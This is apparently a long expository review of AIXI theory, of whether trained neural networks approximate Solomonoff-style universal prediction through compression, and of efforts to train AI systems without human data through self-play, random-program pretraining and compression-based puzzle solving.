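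The framework relies on strong assumptions. Its agents are uncomputable and must all share the same oracle. The new oracle also requires them to share the same prior and to plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Treating actions as evidence can make dogmatic beliefs worse, because an agent may take its own deviation as a sign that it is in a low-reward universe. The paper acknowledges that a practical approximation, such as a neural network, would probably not include a correct description of itself among its hypotheses. Nobody yet knows how much of the framework's benefit such an approximation would keep.

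#### The big world argument

An agent inside the world is also smaller than the world. AIXI keeps its whole history and every hypothesis. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) instead describes a small agent that cannot store everything about the world and has to choose what to take in and what to keep.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalised this in *The World Is Bigger!* They represent the agent as a finite part of an unlimited environment, such as the Game of Life, whose rules also run the agent. However large the agent is, its memory is finite, and there is behaviour it cannot produce. They propose a goal called interactivity, which is high when an agent's future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. They prove that an agent pursuing a practical version of this goal does worse if it ever stops learning.

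This result follows partly from the choice of goal, because an agent whose predictions stop changing has zero interactivity by definition. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about agents that pursue ordinary rewards. Lewandowski and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the agent observed only its own actions. The usual deep nonlinear networks failed to sustain interactivity. Simpler linear networks sustained it, and improved considerably with more layers.

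The basic point about size doesn't depend on this goal. MC-AIXI based its Pac-Man predictions on fewer than four cycles of history. Its designers could not use AIXI's formula to decide what else the program should remember, because AIXI keeps its entire history.

### Which objections would affect a real machine

| Objection | Does it affect AIXI itself? | Does it affect a practical program? |
| --- | --- | --- |
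| The prior depends on the machine | Yes | Yes, but designers can inspect the prior and add exploration |
| Too little exploration | Yes | Yes, especially where mistakes are permanent |
| General predictors must be complex | No, because AIXI is not computable | Hardly, except against an opponent that runs the program's code |
| The agent stands outside its world | Yes | Yes, when it must protect its hardware or predict its equals |
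| The world is bigger than the agent | No, because AIXI has unlimited memory | Yes |

The loss of AIXI's claims to optimality affects only the ideal agent, since engineers can use a program that has no such claim. The problems of exploration and limited memory matter more for building strong AI, but they apply to every learning machine and to people. The self-model problem is more specific to the formal approach, because AIXI's formula treats the agent as separate from its environment. Engineers can give a robot a temperature sensor and a rule for shutting down safely, but they would have to add that rule themselves.

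## Whether trained neural networks approximate universal prediction

While the programs built from AIXI's formula stayed small, companies trained neural networks on a large part of the internet to predict the next piece of text. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues suggest that these networks may be carrying out much of the formal approach, although nobody derived them from it. They argue that a network that learns to predict text also learns to compress it. If the text comes from a great many sources, the network learns to behave like a Bayesian predictor that weighs those sources, much as Solomonoff's predictor weighs programs. They also argue that a good enough predictor can take over most of AIXI's planning, and that search and training on rewards turn it into an agent.

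The link between prediction and compression is a mathematical fact. The rest of the argument holds in theory under ideal conditions, but researchers dispute how far it holds for real networks.

### Why lower log-loss means better compression

Developers train language models to reduce log-loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next. With base-2 logarithms, the total log-loss on a message is also the number of bits needed to store it, give or take two bits. A method called arithmetic coding shows why. Suppose a predictor always gives A a probability of 1/2 and B and C 1/4 each, and the message is AB.

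1. Divide the numbers from 0 to 1 in these proportions. A gets 0 to 0.5, B gets 0.5 to 0.75 and C gets the rest.
2. The first letter is A, so keep 0 to 0.5 and divide it in the same proportions. B now gets 0.25 to 0.375.
3. The numbers in that range are exactly those whose binary form begins 0.010, so the three bits 010 identify the message.

The log-loss is 1 bit for A and 2 bits for B, so the total is also 3 bits. A better predictor that gave B a probability of 1/2 after an A would reduce the total to 2 bits. To decode the message, the receiver runs the same predictor as the sender and reverses the encoding steps.

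Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression* that the usual way of training language models also trains them for maximum compression. Conversely, any compression program can act as a predictor by giving more probability to continuations that add fewer bits to the compressed file. When Delétang and colleagues used gzip, an ordinary file compressor, to complete half-finished rows of pixels in photographs, the results were very noisy. So a compressor isn't necessarily a good predictor, because the quality of its predictions depends on which regularities it can find.

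### How training on many sources produces a Bayesian predictor

Suppose a network trains on 800 unlabeled sequences of coin flips, half from fair coins and half from two-headed coins. All 400 sequences from the two-headed coins begin with two heads, as do about 100 of the others. Of these 500 sequences, about 450 continue with another head. The network's log-loss is therefore lowest if it gives heads a 90% chance after two heads.

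Bayes' rule gave the same 90% for the lever that had paid twice. Nobody has to program the rule into the network, because the proportions of the training data already contain the right answer. Pedro Ortega and colleagues showed in 2019 that any network with the lowest possible log-loss predicts exactly like a Bayesian mixture of its training sources. The network's weights are fixed after training, but its predictions still adapt as it reads more of a sequence, which researchers call in-context learning. If the sources were all possible programs, in the proportions of the universal prior, the best network would predict exactly like Solomonoff's predictor.

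To approximate universal prediction, a network must be able to represent the mixture, and its training method must find it. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) reviews tests on sources simple enough to compute the exact Bayesian answer. In one test, the sources were coins whose bias changed at unknown moments. Over 256 flips, the networks' total log-loss differed from that of the exact method by around a hundredth of a bit.

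In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues did the same with random context trees, the models that MC-AIXI averages over. On sequences of 256 bits, large networks predicted as well as context tree weighting, the exact Bayesian algorithm. On sequences of 1,024 bits, transformers, the network design behind today's language models, failed badly. LSTMs, an older design, did better, and context tree weighting works at any length. The transformers matched the Bayesian predictions at the lengths they were trained on but did not learn a method that carried over to longer sequences.

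Language models are harder to check, because nobody can compute the exact answer for internet text. But Bayesian forecasts must satisfy certain conditions. If a forecaster gives heads a 70% chance now, its forecasts after the next flip must average 70%, because otherwise it could predict how its own forecast would change. Genewein and colleagues' review reports that Falck and colleagues found systematic violations of this condition in leading language models. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory guarantees Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained network. That is true, but it means we can conclude little about an imperfectly trained network from the theory alone.

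### Networks trained on random programs

To get closer to Solomonoff's predictor, Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on the output of random programs. They used a programming language with seven instructions, ran each program for at most 1,000 steps and kept up to 256 symbols of its output. Each network trained on 500,000 batches of 128 sequences, or 64 million sequences.

Most random programs print nothing interesting, but choosing their instructions less evenly produced 137 times as many interesting ones. Under mild conditions, this provably still gives a universal prior, though for a different universal machine, as long as every program keeps some chance of appearing. Developers could therefore favour programs that resemble human tasks and keep the theoretical guarantee, though the choice of machine can matter a great deal in practice.

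Larger networks predicted better, and sequences from longer programs were harder to predict, as expected from the theory. All the networks also beat a benchmark based on the program that generated each sequence, even though they never saw that program. But the benchmark counts only that one program, which makes beating it less impressive. Solomonoff's predictor would beat it too, because it adds up the weights of all the programs that give the same output.

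In a more demanding test, Grau-Moya and colleagues tried the transformers trained on random programs on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and reported a small increase in accuracy. They concluded that such data can teach patterns that carry over to other tasks, but said they could not guarantee that their networks were as universal as Solomonoff's predictor.

### A text model that compresses images and sound

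Language models are far larger than those networks and are trained on far more varied data. If they have become general predictors, they should do well on data unlike anything they trained on. Delétang and colleagues tested this in 2023 with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text. They cut a gigabyte of greyscale photographs and a gigabyte of recorded speech into pieces of 2,048 bytes, then compressed each piece separately using the model's predictions and arithmetic coding. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

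| Compressor | Images | Speech | Images, counting the model's size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PNG, designed for images | 61.7 | 37.6 | 61.7 |
| FLAC, designed for sound | 60.9 | 30.3 | 60.9 |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia (3.2 million parameters) | 215.8 | 228.2 | 216.5 |
| Chinchilla, 1 billion parameters | 62.2 | 24.9 | 262.2 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion parameters | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,048.0 |

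The largest model beat the specialised programs on both kinds of data. (The paper's abstract reports even lower figures for this model, 43.4% and 16.4%, but the later review uses the figures in the table.) The small transformer made the files more than twice as large, so learning to predict text does not automatically produce a general predictor.

The last column matters because the receiver needs the model to decompress the data. At 2 bytes per parameter, the largest model is 140 gigabytes. It saves about 14% of the original size compared with PNG, so it would have to compress about a terabyte of photographs to make up for its own size. Solomonoff's prior also penalises long programs, so a fair comparison has to include the model's size. But counting every parameter may be too harsh. One could instead count the length of the short program that trains the network, plus the network's total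 log-loss as it learns from the data. Delétang and colleagues mention this method but found that it required too much computation for models of this size.

In *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers*, Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 165 gigabytes of text, images or sound, or mixtures of these. Networks with up to 20 million parameters could beat the standard compressors even when the network's own size was counted as part of the compressed data, but they generally did poorly on kinds of data they had not trained on. The ability to compress unfamiliar kinds of data must therefore appear somewhere between 20 million and a billion parameters, unless it depends on the variety of the training data.

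Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make the strongest criticism of this evidence in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They consider compression a weak test of universal prediction. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, and a program can save a lot of space just by using this regularity. Counting statistical patterns of this kind would not help with the digits of π, which Solomonoff's predictor would learn to predict. Zenil and colleagues want tests on sequences that look equally random but come from programs of different lengths. In one of their own experiments, context tree weighting compressed data much better than a transformer did, but was no better at finding the rule behind the data. Their criticism is sound, because Chinchilla's results show only that it adapts quickly to unfamiliar data, which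 many good statistical predictors could also do.

### Do networks prefer simple explanations?

Log-loss does not itself favour short programs. Two predictors that always give the same probabilities have the same log-loss, even if one's program is a thousand times longer. If networks favour simple explanations, as Solomonoff's predictor does, the preference has to come from their design, training method or data.

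There is some reason to expect neural networks to favour simplicity, as the universal prior does. The universal prior favours short programs because random coin flips are more likely to produce them. Random weights may likewise be more likely to produce simple functions, because a simple function leaves many of the weights free to vary, so many settings produce it. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite several papers from 2018 to 2023 which found that networks with random weights favour simple functions, in a way that fits with Kolmogorov complexity. In 2023 Micah Goldblum and colleagues reported that even language models with random weights tend to generate low-complexity sequences. A later paper, *Binarized neural networks converge toward algorithmic simplicity*, presents evidence of a similar tendency during training, in networks whose weights can take only two values.

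This tendency helps explain why networks with billions of parameters predict new data at all. It doesn't guarantee that training will find the shortest program behind the data, or any short program. If one-way functions exist, no fast method can always find one, and training a network counts as fast here. What is simple for a network may also differ from what is simple in a programming language. Context tree weighting uses the same rule at 256 and 1,024 bits, but the transformers did not find a version that worked at both lengths.

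### From prediction to action

AIXI also has to choose actions, and searching for them takes so much computation that AIXItl is impractical. A trained predictor can greatly shorten the search. Levin search takes about 2^l tries to find a program of l bits. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* replaces the program's length with its code length under a trained predictor, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability the predictor assigns it. If a solution is 8,000 bits long and the predictor assigns it a probability of one in a million, its code length is about 20 bits. Sampling from the predictor should then find it after about a million tries, while a blind search would need about 2^8000.

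The reduction comes from experience. If many past programs contained the same useful routine, the predictor learns to expect it, which makes any new program that uses it easier to find. This is the best answer to the calculations that made AIXItl look hopeless. But it helps only with solutions built from parts the predictor has learned to expect, and current language models learned most of those parts from human writing and code.

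A theoretical agent called Self-AIXI goes further and moves most of the planning itself into prediction. Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed it in 2023. Like AIXI, it keeps a weighted mixture of possible environments. It also keeps a mixture of policies, which it uses to predict its own future actions. It doesn't search for the best plan. It estimates how much reward each action would bring if it went on to behave as it predicts, and takes the best one:

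value of an action = the sum over policies and environments of (policy's weight × environment's weight × expected reward after that action)

Suppose the agent knows a maze where it can collect a reward of 0.5 at the entrance or go in to a junction, where turning right gives a reward of 1 and turning left gives 0. The agent assigns a weight of 1/5 to the hypothesis that it always turns right and 4/5 to the hypothesis that it turns at random. It therefore expects to turn right with probability 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, so it values going in at 0.6. At the junction it compares 1 with 0 and turns right. Using Bayes' rule, it then raises its estimated probability of turning right next time to 2/3, and after a second right turn to 3/4. Its estimate of the maze's value improves as it observes its own good choices.

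If staying at the entrance gave a reward of 0.7, the agent would stay there and never test its low estimate of how well it would do inside. AIXI would go in, because it plans ahead and finds that it would turn right. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches AIXI's over time, but such a result has to assume that cases like this don't arise. AIQI, which also doesn't plan, avoids the problem by sometimes acting at random. The theorem shows that self-prediction could replace planning, but not that this would take less computation, since Self-AIXI is no easier to compute exactly than AIXI.

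A chess experiment shows that a neural network can store the results of planning in a general form. According to Genewein and colleagues' review, Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict how Stockfish, a very strong chess engine, would evaluate positions from 10 million games. Without searching ahead, the network solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles and reached a rating of 2299 in a tournament between programs, while Stockfish reached 2711 with 50 milliseconds per move. Nearly all the test positions were new to the network, so it had not simply memorised the answers. But Stockfish had already done the searching when it produced the training data, so the experiment does not show that prediction can replace that planning.

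Language-model agents don't work like Self-AIXI either. *From AGI to ASI* describes the recipe as adding explicit planning on top of the predictor, and leaves open how closely today's agents follow it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that developers usually start with the trained predictor and then adjust it with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. The agent doesn't normally plan by using its predictor to forecast the future.

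The additional training lets a model correct errors that it learns from imitation. Imagine a model that learns from records of an expert who knows which of three doors hides a prize and always opens that door. The records don't mention what the expert knows, and the prize is always behind the opened door, so the model learns to predict a prize behind any door it opens. When it acts for itself, it opens a door at random and confidently predicts that it will win. The review calls such errors causal delusions, which arise because the model treats its own action as evidence of knowledge it doesn't have. To correct the error, the model has to act and see the results, as it does in reinforcement learning.

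### What "approximates" could mean

Other papers make stronger claims than DeepMind's. *Understanding is Compression* (2024) says that large models make it possible to "bypass" the uncomputable universal prior. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) argues that training a language model approximates this prior and that predicting the next word approximates Solomonoff induction.

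As Zenil and colleagues explain it, the argument turns the model's compressed version of a text into a program that prints the text. Solomonoff's sum includes every such program, so their weights add up to a lower limit on the text's universal probability. This limit rises as training reduces the log-loss, but it can still be far too low. A file compressed with gzip also gives a lower limit, yet gzip isn't considered an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Wan and Mei state in their later version that they assume the limit is close to the universal probability, which is what needed proving.

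Saying that a network approximates universal prediction therefore means very little without a limit on the error. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, October 2026) supplied one. If a network's expected total log-loss is η bits higher than the ideal mixture's, then its total squared error, averaged over the sources in their training proportions, is at most 0.69 × η higher than the mixture's.

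For a single source, the result is much worse. A network might predict perfectly except that it guesses at random for 10,000 steps after an opening sequence that the ideal mixture expects once in a million times. Its expected log-loss rises by at most 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.01 bits. But on a source that always begins this way, the network makes 10,000 random guesses where the ideal predictor might be almost certain. Li and Teng proved that for infinitely many environments, the extra error can be of the order of η × 2^K, where K is the environment's complexity in bits. The ideal predictor's total error grows only in proportion to K.

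The results also cover changes in the mix of tasks. If every task is at most C times as common in use as it was in training, the average extra error is of the order of log C + C × η. Developers can therefore limit the error on a rare but important kind of task by giving it a larger share of the training data. Changing the universal machine has an effect similar to changing the mix of tasks. If complexities on two machines differ by up to 7 bits, the factor multiplying η can reach 4^7, or about 16,000.

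This answers the objection that "approximate" has no clear meaning, but nobody can yet apply the answer to a language model. Solomonoff's predictor is uncomputable, so nobody can measure how far a model's log-loss is above the ideal. The theorem also compares a model trained on internet text with the mixture of sources that produced the text, which may be very different from the universal prior.

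Zenil and colleagues tested this directly by giving 26 language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, streams of digits from a set of 177,591 small programs. They compared each model with a counting rule of the kind used in MC-AIXI's context trees. A Bayesian mixture that initially gives this rule a tenth of its weight can never fall more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, behind it. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the rule, the median model 36.5 bits and the worst 128 bits. Over 256 digits, the three best models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture that gave the rule less weight would, while others kept falling further behind.

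The models also assigned probability to symbols that could not occur, perhaps because they were predicting ordinary text. That may explain part of the gap, but a universal predictor would quickly learn to predict only digits. Zenil and colleagues found no sign that larger size or further training brought the models closer to a mixture weighted by program length, but the models they tested were much smaller than the leading ones. They consider newer systems from leading developers, such as Fable and Astra, better candidates because, in their view, these systems are more than purely statistical language models and combine neural networks with methods that build explicit models such as programs and equations.

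Two limits would keep language models from being universal predictors even if training were perfect. First, a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text, whereas a program may need any number of steps to produce its next output. Transformers can sometimes find shortcuts that need far fewer steps. Writing out intermediate reasoning also makes this limit much less severe, since a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 pieces of text passes through a million layers in sequence. Second, the model can read only a limited amount of text at once.

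The other feature is that a model's weights are normally frozen after training. AIXI learns from everything that happens to it, while a language model with frozen weights learns only from its current context. *From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein and colleagues, says AIXI should be compared with the whole method of training a network, since both are learning methods. A trained language model should be compared with an AIXI that has already read the same text. This comparison is fairer to the language model, but it doesn't remove the model's difficulty learning from experience over a long period, which the paper lists among the weaknesses of current systems.

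### Which strength of the claim this could support

The DeepMind authors concede that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and add that superintelligence may arrive before anyone has unified the theory with practice. This counts against direct construction (strength 1), because language models did not come from the formula, but not against strength 2, which is about systems that engineers designed on other grounds.

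The evidence for strength 2 is so far suggestive but weak. Small networks learn to predict like Bayesian mixtures, and large language models adapt to data they never trained on. But a model could be an excellent Bayesian predictor of human writing without being anything like a universal predictor. The two would behave almost identically on text. They should differ on sequences that have short programs but resemble nothing people have written, and the models that Zenil and colleagues tested did badly on such sequences. Strength 2 would be much more convincing if a leading model clearly succeeded on a test like theirs.

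Of the networks discussed here, only those trained on random programs could support strengths 1 and 3, because their training data came from a universal machine and contained no human text. But they are very far from strong AI. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that a universal machine doesn't necessarily give much probability to the tasks people care about, whereas books, code and conversations consist largely of such tasks. Scale alone might not remove this disadvantage.

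## Whether strong AI can be trained without human data

The leading AI systems of late 2026 first learned to predict text written mostly by people, and then improved by trial and error. Programs trained without human data have become superhuman at board games, but none has anything like the range of abilities that strong AI requires. Several groups are trying to build one that does, and investors have put more than a billion dollars into one attempt.

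### How developers build the leading systems

In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a network learns to predict text. The largest developers don't publish exactly what they use, but *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues, 2026) reports that three openly documented collections of training data are 85% to 93% natural language, mostly from the web. The rest is code and mathematics, much of which people also wrote.

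Reinforcement learning comes next. Some rewards come from people who judge the model's answers, and others from automatic checks, such as running a program's tests. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton warn that a model trained on people's judgements can't discover strategies that the judges don't appreciate. (David Silver led the research behind the Go program AlphaGo, and Sutton wrote "The Bitter Lesson".) Any program that passes an automatic check earns the reward, however odd it looks to a person.

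Systems built this way now make discoveries. Besides the proof about fluid flow and the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Genewein and colleagues list a computer-checkable proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much quantum computers can speed up calculations, and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from a single batch. AI has also found and confirmed nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system that would give users powers they shouldn't have, and drafted fixes for them.

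These results were not in the training text. A system that starts from human writing can therefore go beyond what people have written, at least where a computer can check the answer. The results don't show what prediction alone could have achieved, because reinforcement learning and long searches also contributed.

### Prediction and imitation

Silver and Sutton describe training on human data as imitation. They accept that it reproduces many human abilities to a competent level, but think imitation alone probably can't surpass people in many important subjects. An agent that learned to reason from the experts of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical event by the spirits in objects, and one that learned from those of 300 years ago would use Newton's mechanics. People moved from one theory to the next by testing their ideas against the world, which a model that only reads can't do.

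Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, had already objected to this kind of description in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He argues that a predictor may need to be more intelligent than the people whose text it predicts.

One of his examples helps test both views. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes themselves, and one line reads "8051, 83, 97". The writer only had to multiply two primes. A model reads 8051 first, so to predict 83 it has to find the factors, which is far harder than multiplying when the numbers are large. If the model knows only that a two-digit prime comes next, it has to spread its probability over 21 candidates, for a log-loss of about 4.4 bits. If it can find the factors, its log-loss is close to zero. Training therefore keeps favouring improvement long after the model can write a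 list that looks as convincing as the original.

Yudkowsky's point also applies to more ordinary text. The results section of a scientific paper describes what happened in an experiment, so predicting it well requires knowledge of the world as well as of the writer. But a model may never learn to do what its training task demands. Yudkowsky himself says GPT models obviously won't factor large numbers. One reader of his post added that training a network on prediction doesn't settle how the trained network works inside.

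The same list also supports part of Silver and Sutton's view, because a pure predictor will write like the people it predicts, even when predicting them requires more than human ability. Suppose the writer gets one line in twenty wrong, in ways nobody could foresee. The model with the lowest log-loss then gives wrong factors a total probability of 5%, and when it writes its own list, about one line in twenty is wrong, even if it can find the right factors. If all the writers believed a false theory, the best predictor would write as if the theory were true.

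Reinforcement learning can remove this limitation. Factors are easy to check, so developers can reward correct answers and train the model to give them whenever it can. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post said in 2024 that the dispute over pure text predictors was already losing practical importance, because developers were adding other kinds of training.

### Board games

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by learning from thousands of games between people. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves and learned only by playing against itself:

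1. A neural network looks at the board, suggests moves and estimates who will win.
2. A search follows the promising moves further ahead and usually finds a better move than the network's first suggestion.
3. After the game, the network trains to predict the moves that the search chose and the player who won.
4. The improved network guides the next search, which finds better moves still.

According to Google DeepMind (2017), AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reports that this took three days of training. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in that time on 4 specialised processors. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* compares this with the earlier version's 30 million games over several months on 48 processors.

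The result shows that a program can master Go without human games, but not that human games had been holding AlphaGo back, because the new version also used a better learning algorithm. Silver credited algorithms over data and computing power. A later program, AlphaZero, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi the same way. Silver and Sutton say it found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

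People still supplied the rules, a simulator that applied them, and the reward for winning. They also designed the search and the network. These are enough for Go because the simulator reproduces the game exactly and mistakes do no harm. In this narrow setting, learning without human data (strength 3) clearly works.

### Language models that practise without human solutions

Mathematics has a similar advantage, since a computer can check a formal proof. Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years. It then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

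Two systems from 2025 went further and practised without human solutions to copy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, worked on mathematics and programming problems and received rewards for correct answers. In Absolute Zero, the model also invents its own programming problems, and a computer runs the code to check the answers.

The names are slightly misleading, because both systems started from language models already trained on human text. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* that most self-play with language models starts this way.

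The starting point matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. Suppose a model solves a problem in 2% of its attempts. In 64 attempts, it has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once, and training can then make the successful steps more likely. A network with random weights would write gibberish and might not succeed in a trillion attempts, which would leave it with no reward to learn from. An untrained network playing Go against itself doesn't have this problem, because one side wins even when both move at random.

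### Training on the output of random programs

Another way to avoid the gibberish stage is to pre-train on text that no person wrote. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained networks on random programs to imitate Solomonoff induction. Later researchers tested whether such training helps with real data.

*Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) explains the idea with two monkeys, one typing at random on a typewriter and the other on a computer. The monkey at the computer should produce the works of Shakespeare sooner, because it only has to type a program that prints them, and such a program can be shorter than the works. Running random input through a computer adds structure, though no information, and some kinds of that structure also occur in real data.

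Bloem passed random characters through small neural networks with random weights, and often passed the output through more such networks. Bloem then trained a transformer on about 20 million of the resulting sequences, each 512 characters long. Without any training on real data, the transformer predicted Wikipedia, a German book and computer code much better than chance. It also beat a simple rule that predicts the next character by counting which characters have followed the last few. Larger models did better, but even they failed at some very simple tasks, such as predicting that six random bits would repeat in reverse order.

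When Bloem trained one of these models further on Wikipedia or Linux code, it reached its final level of performance about a million sequences sooner than a model that started from scratch. But the two ended up at a similar level, and the saving leaves out the 20 million random sequences the first model had already trained on. Bloem had also used samples of the real data to choose the settings, so some human influence remained.

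#### Letting a model choose the programs

A network learns very little from most random programs. Cowsik and colleagues therefore trained two networks together, both starting from random weights. A generator writes short programs, and a learner tries to predict their output. The generator receives a reward for programs that help the learner.

Measuring that help is the hard part. They first considered rewarding programs whose output was hard to predict, but a program can make its output as unpredictable as you like by adding random bytes. Their solution compares the change a program's output would make to the learner with the direction the learner has moved since the halfway point of its training so far. Suppose the learner has only two adjustable numbers, and recent training has moved them by (2, 0). Leaving out a scaling factor, a program that would move them by (1, 0) scores 2 × 1 + 0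 × 0 = 2, while one that would move them by (0, 1) scores zero. A pattern the learner has mastered hardly moves the numbers, and random noise moves them in no consistent direction, so both score low.

By round 256, the generator had found a program that prints the powers of three, and by round 512, one that prints the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Cowsik and colleagues found neither sequence among the outputs of 164 million programs drawn at random.

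The learner's predictions of real text, images, speech, music, code and DNA improved steadily with computing power, although it had never trained on any of them. On web text, each tenfold increase in computation removed about 25% of the log-loss above an estimated minimum, while published results for training on real text correspond to reductions of 10% to 20%. A network trained on programs drawn at random improved much more slowly. The learner also learned some new tasks from examples. It could usually add numbers after about eight examples, and it learned to reverse strings almost perfectly.

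This is the strongest evidence so far that a network can acquire general abilities from computation alone. The experiment was small, with models of fewer than 25 million parameters. People chose the programming language, including ten ready-made instructions, and picked the reward after trying several. They also tuned the settings on web text and DNA. Training on human-designed artificial grammars gave better results on text and code but worse results on images and sound.

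#### What self-play cannot teach

The fast rate of improvement doesn't make self-play a better way to learn English, because the estimated minimum is itself higher. Cowsik and colleagues explain this with a formula for a model's log-loss:

loss = minimum + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D_c^β + C ÷ D_u^γ

N is the size of the model. D_c is the amount of information it has about the particular world that produced the data, and D_u is its experience of patterns that occur in many worlds, such as copying and nesting. The other letters are constants. Self-play increases only D_u, so it does not shrink the term with D_c. A model cannot learn from computation alone that Paris is the capital of France, or what an English word means.

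Many tasks that strong AI has to do, such as advising on a contract, require a human language. A machine that had never encountered human text or behaviour could not do them, however intelligent it was. Strength 3 is therefore plausible only on a looser reading, in which the machine uses no human data to develop its ability to reason and learn, and then picks up languages and facts from people as a newcomer would.

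*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) proposes a long-term plan to pre-train language models only on artificial data, then use a limited, carefully chosen set of texts to teach meaning. The artificial data come from grids of cells like those in the Game of Life, but with neural networks as the rules. A brief first stage of training on these data, before ordinary training, worked better than the same kind of stage on web text.

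So far, artificial data have only reduced the need for real data. When Cowsik and colleagues continued training their learner on recorded sounds, it needed about 35% less data than a fresh network, though its advantage had shrunk considerably by the end. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) treats abstract data as a complement to ordinary training data as well as a substitute for it.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested a first stage of this kind on models with up to 7 billion parameters. For 500 steps, the models trained on sequences of interleaved brackets, such as "( [ ( ] ) )", in which every bracket that opens must later close. A model with 3 billion parameters then needed at least 21 billion fewer tokens (words or parts of words) of ordinary training data to do as well as one that skipped this stage. Using ordinary text for the 500 steps brought almost no benefit, so the brackets themselves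 must have helped. Earlier researchers thought the brackets taught models a kind of grammar, but this evidence fits better with an improved ability to find things mentioned much earlier in a text. The benefit largely disappeared when the later training data contained no web text.

### Solving puzzles by compression alone

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) describes CompressARC, a system that does no pre-training. It was designed for ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles based on Chollet's ideas about measuring intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to apply that rule to a new grid.

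CompressARC treats the puzzle as data to compress:

1. It creates a small network with 76,000 random weights for this puzzle alone.
2. The network turns a short code into a full set of grids, including the missing answer.
3. Training reduces the number of bits needed for the code and for correcting any errors in the grids that the puzzle shows. The missing answer can be anything.
4. After 2,000 training steps, which take about 20 minutes, the program reads off the answer that the network has filled in.

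The shortest description of the known grids should use the hidden rule, so the missing grid should follow that rule too. In one puzzle, a box's colour depends on whether it is at the top, bottom, left or right. After 50 steps the network had copied the lines between the boxes, and after 350 it had the right colour for each direction. Liao and Gu looked inside the code and found what amounted to a table matching colours to directions.

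CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles. An ordinary image network that also trained only on the puzzle it was given solved 0.75%. Liao and Gu's paper won third prize in a contest based on these puzzles, and the organisers' report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), calls the program's ability to generalise "remarkable". OpenAI's o3, which had learned from internet text, had already scored 87.5% on a similar set in 2024.

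Compression clearly helps here, with hardly any data, but much of the success comes from the network's design. Liao and Gu built the network so that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours makes no difference, gave it operations such as shifting a picture by one pixel, and used a separate set of training puzzles to guide these choices. They also needed the puzzles' fixed format of paired grids. The method is not a strict search for the shortest program, because the quantity that CompressARC minimises has no term for the network's 76,000 weights.

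### The bet on experience

Silver and Sutton think that AI is entering an "era of experience", in which agents learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They argue that developers have used up most of the human data good enough to improve a strong model, or soon will. Genewein and colleagues also think that data generated by agents acting in simulations and in the real world may overcome a shortage.

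Unlike chatbots, the agents that Silver and Sutton have in mind would keep learning for months or years, act through computers and laboratory equipment, and receive rewards from measurable results. An agent designing materials might receive a reward for the strength of a sample, whether or not an expert liked the design. The agents might also stop reasoning in human language, which Silver and Sutton doubt is the most efficient medium for thought.

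Silver left DeepMind to test this idea at a new London company, Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation. This was Europe's largest ever seed investment (a startup's first major funding). By September the company had added six senior people whom it calls cofounders, four of them from DeepMind.

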